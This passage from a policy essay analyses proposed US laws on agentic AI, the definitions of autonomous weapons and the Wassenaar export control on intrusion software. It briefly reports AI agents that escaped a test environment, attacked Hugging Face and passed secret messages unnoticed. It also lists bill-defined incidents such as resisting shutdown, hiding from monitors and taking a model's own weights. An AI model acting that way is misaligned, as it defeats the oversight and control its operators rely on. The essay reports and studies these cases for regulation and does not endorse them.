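In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) argues that the technology to enforce such duties doesn't exist yet. Nobody can reliably record why an agent acted as it did, and when many agents interact it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them. She also notes that the FTC has lost much of its independence since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners. That matters more if the registry becomes a licence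 to operate, because whoever controls the commission would then decide which agents Americans may use.

### Triggers based on events and activities

Two other proposals in Congress don't depend on classifying an agent in advance. One would let the government act after certain events, and the other would ban an activity.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July. The bill would require companies that sell access to the most expensive AI systems to be able to stop them, cut off users and report dangerous incidents. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a lesser measure. A company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Lieu, now chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the bill before the current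 session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The incidents include interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill's examples include changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

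These examples are fairly clear, but the general definition is broad. A sales chatbot that learns to flatter customers for higher ratings could be pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, and the definition doesn't require any harm. The definition also handles deliberate misuse badly, because an agent that a criminal runs to rob a bank has the goal its operator intended.

It is unclear whether the bill covers the Hugging Face attack. The bill excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means a controlled attempt to expose a system's faults. The attack began in a test, and because the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", it is unclear whether that test ended when the agents escaped. The agents were also trying to find the answers to a task OpenAI had set, so they arguably pursued the intended goal by unintended means. The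 bill's text is marked as drafted on 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain why it fits the case poorly.

The bill might not cover the company in such a case. It applies to a company that makes a system available to third parties and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had not yet released the escaped model. On a literal reading, an unreleased model falls outside the bill however dangerous it is, although a court might treat a company's models as a single technology, and the Secretary could revise the definition by rule.

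Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would act earlier. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes a summary Khanna gave CNBC in September. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

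The part about containment and shutdown controls would work well as a legal test. A developer rarely has an innocent reason to let a model rewrite its own shutdown controls, and the change would usually leave a trace in the software. Self-improvement is harder to define. A model might fix one bug in the code that trains its successor, write most of that code, or choose the experiments and run the training itself. If an engineer approves every training run, it is unclear whether the model has improved itself or the engineer has used a tool. The persistent purchasing assistant also improves by saving notes on past orders, but nobody would want to ban it for that.

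A more cautious bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have federal officials track self-improvement, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Tracking could show where a useful threshold lies, but it wouldn't stop anyone from crossing it.

Khanna's plan also includes criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, logs, kill switches or containment systems. This is the easiest part to enforce, because a prosecutor only has to show what a person did, not whether a model improved itself or what goal it had.

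### Approval in name only

A cap on unapproved actions achieves very little if people approve requests without reading them. They often do.

Android used to ask users to approve a list of permissions, such as access to contacts, before installing an app. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list. In an online survey of about 300 people, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. People may be more careful when an agent wants to spend their money, but an agent may ask for approval throughout the day, rather than once per app as Android did.

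Professional reviewers can be just as careless when their employer wants speed. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the American health insurer Cigna used a program to flag claims for rejection and had its doctors sign off on the rejections, often in batches. The doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Many states required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refused it on medical grounds, and Cigna could show a doctor's signature on every rejection. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

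A strict cap can make this worse. Suppose an employee oversees 50 jobs a day like the one that stocked the café, each stopping 19 times for approval. Reviewing the 950 requests would take nearly eight hours at 30 seconds each, or 19 minutes at Cigna's pace. If the legislature halves the cap to ten actions, each job stops 39 times, and careful review would take more than 16 hours a day. The employer would have to hire more reviewers or accept nominal approval, and most employers would probably choose the second. One request that shows the whole order and its total price would protect the café better than 19 interruptions, most of them during searches.

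The design of a request also seems to matter. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings that a website's security certificate might not be genuine, while Firefox users clicked through about a third. The two browsers also had different users, so design may not explain the whole gap, but a law could reasonably specify what an approval screen must show. The scaffold should generate the description of each action, because an agent that writes its own request can leave out the part a reviewer would reject. Even then, a shopper may not understand a forty-line computer command after reading all of it.

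ControlAI's British draft addresses careless approval by disregarding human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". The phrase "meaningful human control", from the debate over autonomous weapons, has a similar aim. Either wording would help a court after the fact, but neither gives an inspector anything to measure. A law could instead require companies to plant bad requests among the real ones and record how many their reviewers reject. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. The legislature could set a pass mark, such as rejecting nine in ten of the planted requests, and a reviewer who approved everything would fail. This test would suit businesses with paid reviewers much better than people shopping at home.

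### Whether conduct rules come too late

Another objection is that a conduct-based law applies only after an agent has acted, and by then the harm may have begun. This is why Cohen and his co-authors want to stop developers from building the most dangerous agents.

The objection applies strongly to the Kill Switch Act. The Secretary may give an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred", and a company has 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice its agents' secret messages, so in a similar case the government might first hear of the problem about a month after it began. The bill tells the Secretary to consider measures for a "credible risk" when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but the emergency power doesn't cover risks. Congress could extend it to cover them, but officials could then shut down a widely used product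 because of a prediction. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) already finds it dangerously unclear when a shutdown would be justified.

A law can prohibit conduct whether or not it causes harm. Drunk driving is illegal even if the driver gets home safely. Similarly, under a cap of 20 unapproved actions, the twenty-first is a breach even if nothing goes wrong, and the scaffold can block it automatically. Osogami's filings would come before deployment. Even under the Kill Switch Act, an agent hiding from a monitor can be an incident before it has hurt anyone.

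These precautions work only while the agent stays within software its developer controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. A counter in the scaffold can't count the actions of a copy running somewhere else. If a developer has published a model's weights, it can't switch off other people's copies, and anyone with a copy can run it without the counter.

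## How governments have defined autonomous weapons

Diplomats have met since 2014 to discuss weapons that act with too little human involvement. Their task is in one respect easier than defining a prohibited software agent, because everyone agrees that the moment that matters is when the weapon applies force to a target. But the four best-known definitions differ on whether weapons that navies and armies have used for decades count as autonomous.

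### Four definitions

The United States defines autonomous weapons in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The definition covers a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The word "can" makes this a test of capability, so a weapon qualifies even while its crew has the automatic mode switched off. The word "further" means that switching the weapon on does not count as intervention. A weapon also qualifies if its crew can override it.

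The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It bans neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but weapons that defend staffed ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them.

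British military doctrine from 2011, repeated in 2017, used a much narrower definition. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and of choosing its own actions to achieve a desired result. A machine that only followed complicated instructions was "automated", no matter how little its crew did.

China's working papers for the UN talks in 2018 and 2022 list five features. The later paper uses them to identify "unacceptable" autonomous weapons:

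- The weapon is lethal.
- No person intervenes or controls it at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon presumably must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable under China's definition, because otherwise lethality alone would rule out a rifle. China accepts even highly autonomous weapons if people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the laws of war.

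The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has the broadest definition. Since 2021, its definition has covered weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The ICRC explains that a person activates the weapon, and its sensors then trigger a strike when they detect something that fits a general target profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank. The user therefore doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

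### The same weapons under each definition

A ship's close-in defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, uses radar to find, track and shoot down incoming missiles, and in automatic mode it fires without human approval. If the radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away flying at 300 metres a second, the crew has 50 seconds to respond. A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target. Israel's Harpy searches for radar transmitters by itself, while other models send video to an operator who picks the target. Some homing missiles lock on to one tank before launch, while others select from several tanks after launch.

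| Weapon | US directive | Older UK test | China's "unacceptable" list | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun in automatic mode | Covered, usually exempt from senior review | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Loitering munition that finds radars itself | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Loitering munition whose operator picks each target | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
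| Homing missile locked on to one tank before launch | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Homing missile that picks one tank from a group the operator chose | Not covered (semi-autonomous) | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Simple anti-vehicle mine | Expressly excluded | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, as a rudimentary case |

The American and ICRC definitions use nearly the same words but give different results for a missile that picks one tank from a group. Under the American definition, the missile is semi-autonomous because an operator selected the group, while the ICRC definition makes it autonomous because no person chose the specific tank.

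No existing weapon meets the British or Chinese definition. Britain declared for years that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, but its definition was so narrow that this required it to give up nothing. Britain acknowledged in its 2017 doctrine that such weapons did not exist. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of most other governments and made it harder for Britain to take part in the debate.

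China's list of five features excludes even mines, which are lethal, need nobody to fire them, can't be called off and don't distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones. They are excluded because they don't learn. A manufacturer could also exempt a much more sophisticated weapon by adding an off switch that no crew would ever have time to use. A weapon with all five features would already be illegal, because the laws of war prohibit indiscriminate attacks. China announced in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them, but a ban with a definition like this would restrict it very little.

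A drone that takes its orders through a large language model might now meet the British test, which no earlier system had met, because it could receive a general instruction and work out its own plan. The test would still not cover the close-in gun or the Harpy, and an inspector would have no obvious way to tell whether the drone "understood" anything.

### Judgment or control

Most of these definitions identify weapons that act without a person. Two phrases have dominated the separate debate over how much a person has to do.

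The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and many governments that want a treaty adopted it or a similar phrase. They usually mean that a person should understand how the weapon works and what it is likely to hit, limit where and for how long it operates, and be able to intervene in time. There is no agreement on how much of each is enough.

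The United States prefers the wording of Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials argue that a person can have a lot of control over a weapon and exercise little judgment, or the reverse. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, they described an operator who controls every part of a weapon but approves its recommended strikes by reflex, and so exercises little judgment. Conversely, a captain who switches on a close-in gun because missiles are approaching has exercised judgment, even though the gun then picks its targets faster than any person could.

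This criticism of "control" is fair. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as an incoming missile. The crew fired, killing both airmen. The crew controlled the launch but had little time to check the classification they relied on. Doctors who sign off on insurance denials in about a second present a similar problem.

But "appropriate" lets the government that owns the weapon decide what is enough. The word allows different levels for different weapons and situations, and the directive sets no minimum. This works for an internal instruction because senior officials can reject a weapon they dislike, but it would work badly in a treaty, where each country would judge its own weapons. "Meaningful" is nearly as vague, but it at least rules out involvement that makes no difference.

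The two camps had partly merged their language by March 2026, when the UN draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Including each camp's preferred word makes the phrase easier to adopt, but whoever applies it will still have to resolve the disagreement.

### Regulating without an agreed definition

Some governments doubt that a definition is necessary. The United States argued early in the talks that a general understanding of the weapons' characteristics would be enough. Britain dropped its old definition and, in 2024, declined a House of Lords committee's request to adopt a new one.

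There are good reasons not to define autonomous weapons in detail. A country that dislikes a treaty can delay it for years by arguing over definitions, and a detailed definition may be out of date by the time everyone has signed. Many of the rules also don't need one. If a law prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit, a court can apply it to a drone or a mine without deciding whether the weapon is autonomous. A duty to test new weapons in realistic conditions can also apply whether or not they are autonomous.

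But a rule that applies only to autonomous weapons has to identify them. A soldier or manufacturer who could go to prison for having one needs to know beforehand which weapons count, so the case for omitting a definition is much weaker for a ban than for general duties.

The ICRC avoids much of the difficulty by defining autonomous weapons broadly but proposing to ban only two kinds, those whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. The rest would be legal if supervised and kept within limits on their targets, duration and area, so navies could keep the close-in gun even if it counts as an autonomous weapon.

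### The UN text of September 2026

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 framework treaty has five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Its members set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons in 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

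In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands, which chaired the group, then drafted and repeatedly revised what diplomats called the rolling text. Support for the text grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

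*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) describes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator set the parameters of the target. Otherwise, a commander who programmed a drone to attack any vehicle above 30 tonnes in a certain valley could avoid this definition by claiming to have intervened in every strike.

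The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, examines the new wording. The components now only have to be "operating together" rather than functionally integrated, and the system must be "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target, with loss of life as the result, without its human operator intervening. The chair said the change to "operating together" left the meaning the same, but Sari doubts this. A weather station may send data to a missile battery that could fire without the data, so the two are not functionally integrated, but they arguably operate together. In a military network, one sensor might find the target today and another tomorrow, so nobody could determine in advance which equipment makes up the weapon.

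Sari adds that "capable of" could cover equipment merely because it might contribute to a strike. States might then have to put ordinary sensors through the legal review that the law of armed conflict requires for new weapons. He doesn't think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but it isn't clear that the experts intended it.

By contrast, the words about loss of life narrow the definition, and they do not appear in the corresponding sentence of the December draft. A close-in gun that shoots only at missiles kills nobody when it works as intended, so its owner could argue that it falls outside the new definition. A gun that can also shoot down crewed aircraft would be harder to exclude.

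In August, while the report was still a draft, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the definition "workable and principled" and asked governments not to narrow it. The draft prohibited using these weapons when their effects could not be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require, and it listed measures for keeping human judgment and control.

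The ICRC wanted rules that went further than existing law. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a machine may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. It also wanted to restore an earlier provision that limited targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries troops in the morning may be a legitimate target then, but it could be full of civilians by the time an autonomous weapon finds it. Without such additions, the text risked merely restating existing law. Its broad definition would then have little more effect than China's narrow one, because it would cover more weapons without placing new limits on them.

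The adopted report disappointed supporters of a treaty. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, reported that wording on human control and protection had been removed. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### The November review conference

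The next step was the convention's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador proposed a slower schedule, with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

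On 21 November, states at the conference agreed to two more years of talks. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The agreement does not settle whether any future rules will be legally binding. The Swiss chair called it a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

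*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which is critical of the outcome, traces how the commitment weakened over the last two days of talks. A majority had begun the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol. On Friday that became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

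The experts had settled on a definition of an autonomous weapon eleven weeks before that argument, which was about other matters, and the definition didn't bring a ban much closer. They may have found it easier to agree because no obligation yet depended on the definition. If negotiators attach a prohibition to it, governments will probably have particular weapons in mind when they reopen the questions about networks, capability and loss of life.

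The convention works by consensus among 128 parties, so any of them can block a binding text. Supporters of one could negotiate it elsewhere, as happened with the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three could still stigmatise the weapons, but it would not bind the countries best able to build them.

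### Trump and Xi on human control

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Geneva conference. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their understanding on military AI in an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent referred to AI as "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term.

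He gave at least two versions. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". In the second, no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A close-in gun makes a military decision when it chooses which missile to shoot first, so the first clause of the first version would require a person to take part in that choice. Under the second version, once somebody had ordered the operation to start, the gun could fire freely, and so could a swarm of drones. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since a person who receives a report is arguably involved.

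EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the United States and China to keep AI under human control. That could also cover civilian AI, but it is no more precise. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI.

An earlier statement was much clearer. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not define "control" and has no means of verification, but both governments know which decision it concerns.

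### From weapons to software agents

The nuclear statement is clear because it concerns a single decision, and the weapons definitions can at least refer to a single function, applying force. A general software agent has no single function to refer to. The wide-scope purchasing assistant, for example, searches websites, writes emails and pays bills, and each step may be trivial or ruinous depending on the rest of the job. A statute prohibiting agents that "select and engage" without a person would have to specify what they select and what counts as engaging it.

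A drafter could instead list critical acts, such as making a payment, running code on someone else's computer, copying a model's weights or changing shutdown controls. The American wording adapts quite well to each one. For payments, the law could cover an agent that, once activated, can choose a seller and pay without further intervention by a person. That would cover the assistant that bought the plane ticket to Japan. The list would miss an agent that ruins someone's reputation by email, but adding email would extend the law to a large share of ordinary office software.

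The phrase "once activated" is also harder to apply to software. A missile flies for minutes and a loitering munition for hours, so the commander who launches one can still predict fairly well the conditions in which it will strike. The persistent purchasing assistant could be activated in January and still be placing orders in December, after its owner has forgotten the instruction. A law on agents would need to specify when an activation expires or require a new one for each job.

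The ICRC's two steps apply much better to AI agents. A legislature could define agents broadly for registration and record-keeping, then prohibit a much smaller group. The word "can" would be acceptable in the broad definition but dangerous in the prohibition, because it would make approval steps irrelevant there, as ControlAI's test of "independent" skills does. The US military can reasonably classify a close-in gun in manual mode with one in automatic mode because the classification leads at most to a review.

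The British and Chinese definitions suggest that a ban may draw support from parties it would not restrict. An AI company, for example, could endorse a prohibition on agents that nobody can switch off, since it would never describe its own product that way. Before accepting such a definition, a legislature should test it against existing products, as the table above does for weapons, to see whether it would prohibit any of them.

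Weapons law also relies on institutions that software lacks. Armies have commanders who answer for an attack, and the laws of war apply to a new weapon even if no treaty mentions it. Fraud and negligence law can apply to a person who misuses an agent, but a hobbyist who connects a model to a bank account has no superior who answers for the result and usually needs no review beforehand. The Pentagon did not try to cover software agents with its weapons definition, and its 2012 directive expressly excluded autonomous systems for cyberspace operations.

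## The export control on intrusion software and its definition

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports connected with "intrusion software", roughly software that secretly takes over a phone or computer. They acted after reports that companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. Their wording also covered much of the work that protects computers from attack, and they took four years to correct the wording.

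The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 at the time) that has kept common export-control lists since 1996. The lists cover conventional arms and "dual-use" goods, which are mainly civilian but can serve military purposes. Members change the lists by consensus, usually each December. The lists have no legal force in a country until it writes them into its own law, and each country decides which exports to license. A licence requirement is milder than a ban because a company may still make the product, sell it at home and apply to sell it abroad.

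### The definition and the controlled items

The control grew out of French and British proposals, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute. In testimony to Congress, Wolf (2016), then head of export controls at the US Commerce Department, named three suppliers whose products the control was meant to cover: Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma/FinFisher in Germany and Vupen in France.

Software must meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. It must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also extract data, alter data, or change how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The definition explicitly excludes debuggers, software that enforces copyright, and software that owners install to track lost equipment, among other products.

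Intrusion software is not itself controlled. Wolf explained that anyone with an infected phone could otherwise become an unwitting exporter, for example by forwarding an infected email to another country. Slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement add that every piece of intrusion software is different, which would make a list of them useless. The members controlled three related things instead:

- systems and equipment for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software
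- software for the same purposes
- technology, meaning technical data and assistance, for developing intrusion software

In a typical spyware sale, the intrusion software is the program on a target's phone, and the controlled item is the system a police officer uses to choose targets and read their messages.

### Why it covered defensive work

The two-part test describes what software does, and people who defend computers need software that does the same things. A security firm hired by a bank has to find out whether an intruder could get in unnoticed, so its testing product imitates an intruder. The bank has agreed to this, but the definition doesn't mention consent.

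Companies also told the Commerce Department that tools for removing malicious software have to interact with that software, which could count as "communication with" intrusion software. Like intrusion software, some ordinary products that patch or extend other programs bypass protections and change how those programs run.

The entry on technology reached furthest. A researcher who finds a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could use, often has to explain to the manufacturer exactly how an attacker would use it, so that the manufacturer can judge the danger and test a repair. But that explanation may also count as technology for developing intrusion software. American export rules don't apply to published information, so a researcher could have published the details without a licence, even though attackers could read them, but might have needed one to report the flaw privately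 to a foreign manufacturer.

Experts involved in the negotiations said the aim was to curb trade in systems for spreading and running intrusion software, including large commercial surveillance programs, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. They said the aim was not to control tools that researchers use legitimately, but the definition didn't contain that limit.

### The American proposal

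The United States normally adopts Wassenaar changes without asking for comments first, but Commerce officials grew worried while drafting this one and published it as a proposal on 20 May 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, with almost no exemptions other than for exports for the US government. Officials would normally have refused a licence for products that exploit flaws unknown to the manufacturer. They could also have demanded parts of an applicant's source code.

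The bureau stated outright that the control covered testing products and unpublished research on vulnerabilities. Critics were therefore not inventing an extreme reading.

Goodwin (2016), a lawyer at Microsoft, gave the example of a researcher in Switzerland who reports a possible flaw, which an American employee then needs to discuss in detail. She said this happened at Microsoft more than 1,000 times a year. The employee would probably need a licence, which would take six to ten hours to prepare and about 30 days to obtain. Sharing the results with Microsoft's developers might require more licences, depending on their nationalities. She estimated that the company's existing work would need hundreds or thousands of licences.

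If each of those 1,000 reports had needed its own application, the paperwork would have taken 6,000 to 10,000 hours a year, the work of three to five full-time employees. Microsoft could have afforded to hire them, but the month's delay would have done more damage, because customers would have stayed exposed while the company waited for permission to investigate. This is close to a worst case, since the bureau expected to issue broad licences for certain customers and destinations, and one of those might have covered many reports.

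The bureau received 264 comments, and Wolf called virtually all of them negative. Commenters mainly objected that the definition was too broad, that it put a heavy burden on legitimate business and that the technology entry could cripple research. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Wassenaar* (2016), the transcript of a joint hearing that January, records that 125 members of Congress had also written to the president's national security adviser. At the hearing, Representative Michael McCaul asked why the government had not used sanctions, which would target bad actors without restricting everyone else's tools.

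Officials mostly conceded the point. Wolf promised that the proposed rule would not become final. Ann Ganzer of the State Department, which had negotiated the control, told the hearing that with the information she now had, "clearly we would have negotiated differently" (Nextgov, *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber*, 2016). On 29 February 2016, Langevin welcomed the administration's decision to renegotiate the control with the other members (*Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*, 2016).

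### Effects on researchers

The American proposal never took effect, so most of the harm its critics predicted did not happen. The best-documented disruption occurred in Japan, which had already adopted the control.

Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers win prizes for demonstrating flaws in phones and computers. Early in 2015 the organisers warned entrants to ask their lawyers whether they needed export authorisation, according to Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015*. Hewlett-Packard (HP), the main sponsor, then withdrew from the mobile contest planned for Tokyo that November because of "the complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses". SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement* reported that HP had spent more than $1 million researching the export rule changes.

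Goodwin told Congress that the contest had been cancelled. But its organiser, Ruiu (2015), wrote in his announcement, *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, that it would go ahead without HP and that he was looking for other sponsors. He called the contest the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording.

HP had sponsored a similar contest in Vancouver that March, although Canada was also a Wassenaar member. Ruiu found Canada's version of the control much clearer, according to an Ars Technica report reproduced by MacSurfer. In Japan, for example, it was unclear how the law would treat demonstration code that somebody finished in Tokyo and carried home to the United States on a memory stick. The contest returned to Tokyo in autumn 2017, according to an announcement by the Zero Day Initiative, which runs it. Wassenaar members did not amend the text until shortly afterward, so the definition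 alone had not made the event impossible.

Defenders of the control thought the objections were exaggerated. Access Now, a digital-rights group, compared the new entries with the documentation of existing products and found that the entries were narrowly tailored to technology whose only purpose was surveillance. Van Diepen (2016), a State Department official, accepted that the American proposal had "missed the mark" but pointed out that most other members had applied the control for over a year "without apparent controversy".

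Van Diepen's evidence is better than Access Now's, which is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's own statement about testing products. Other countries' experience suggests that the same definition can be tolerable or damaging depending on how officials apply it. That experience is weaker evidence that the definition itself was good. Researchers may have had little trouble because officials didn't apply the words literally, and HP's withdrawal shows that a company can't safely rely on such leniency.

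### The exemptions of 2017 and 2021

The members published three changes in December 2017. They replaced the words about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", so a tool that only interacts with malicious software is no longer clearly covered. They exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also exempted products that only provide basic software updates authorised by the owner of the receiving system.

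The United States took almost four more years to write its own rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (October 2021) created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send the controlled items to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception excludes embargoed countries and most government customers in other countries of concern. It also excludes private customers in some of those countries, except banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies.

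The exception also doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item on a computer system without authorisation from the system's owner, operator or administrator. This condition adds the consent requirement that the definition lacks. A company selling spyware to a friendly country's police might pass the test for customers, but it would normally know that the owners of the targeted phones had not consented.

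The changes affect typical American exports roughly as follows.

| Export | 2015 proposal | Rule in force since March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware system for a foreign police force | Licence | Licence |
| Testing product for a French bank to use on its own network | Licence | Usually no licence |
| Private report of a flaw to a Swiss manufacturer | Probably a licence | No licence |
| Tool that only removes malicious software | Arguably a licence | Probably not controlled |
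| Report of a flaw, published for everyone | No licence | No licence |

The bureau estimated that the rule would produce 170 new licence applications a year. At 29.6 minutes each and $30 an hour, they would cost $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but nobody supplied a better figure. The estimate covers only the time needed to submit an application, not the time needed to find out whether one is necessary. At Goodwin's six to ten hours each, the 170 applications would cost about $31,000 to $51,000, still far less than HP reportedly spent on legal research.

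The bureau received only 12 comments this time, which supports the defenders' view that the exemptions repaired most of the damage. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2022), a few commenters still found the exemptions too narrow, because researchers also share information unrelated to fixing a particular flaw. Another objected that companies would have to check whether a foreign researcher worked for a government before talking to them. The bureau agreed that they sometimes would, but kept the requirement.

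The final rule also closed a loophole. A company could have moved a controlled product into a different legal category by adding encryption features, and that category had its own licence exception with no equivalent test of purpose. The bureau copied the restriction on unauthorised use into that exception.

### Hacking Team's licence

A definition can cover the right product and still fail to stop its sale. Hacking Team sold spyware to governments, and Citizen Lab researchers had found evidence of its use in Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. In March 2014 the campaign group Privacy International asked Italian officials to use a "catch-all" power to require licences for the company's sales. Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* recounts that the officials did so because of human rights concerns, and that the company then had to seek approval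 for every export. Hacking Team warned senior officials that this could destroy its business.

The Wassenaar control took effect across the European Union in January 2015. On 3 April, Italy gave Hacking Team a global authorisation to sell in 46 countries without further approval. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* lists the countries, which include Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt and Kazakhstan. The company still had to report where its exports went, but it faced less scrutiny than under the earlier, improvised measure, even though the new control was written with its product in mind.

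That summer somebody hacked the company and published its internal files, including its customer list. Italy did not revoke the licence until the following spring. The ministry cited "changed political circumstances" in some of the company's markets, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder*. Many people linked the decision to the murder of Giulio Regeni, an Italian researcher, in Cairo, although the ministry named no country. Hacking Team could still sell within the EU, and *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016) reported that the company expected approvals for sales elsewhere.

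### The control in 2025 and 2026

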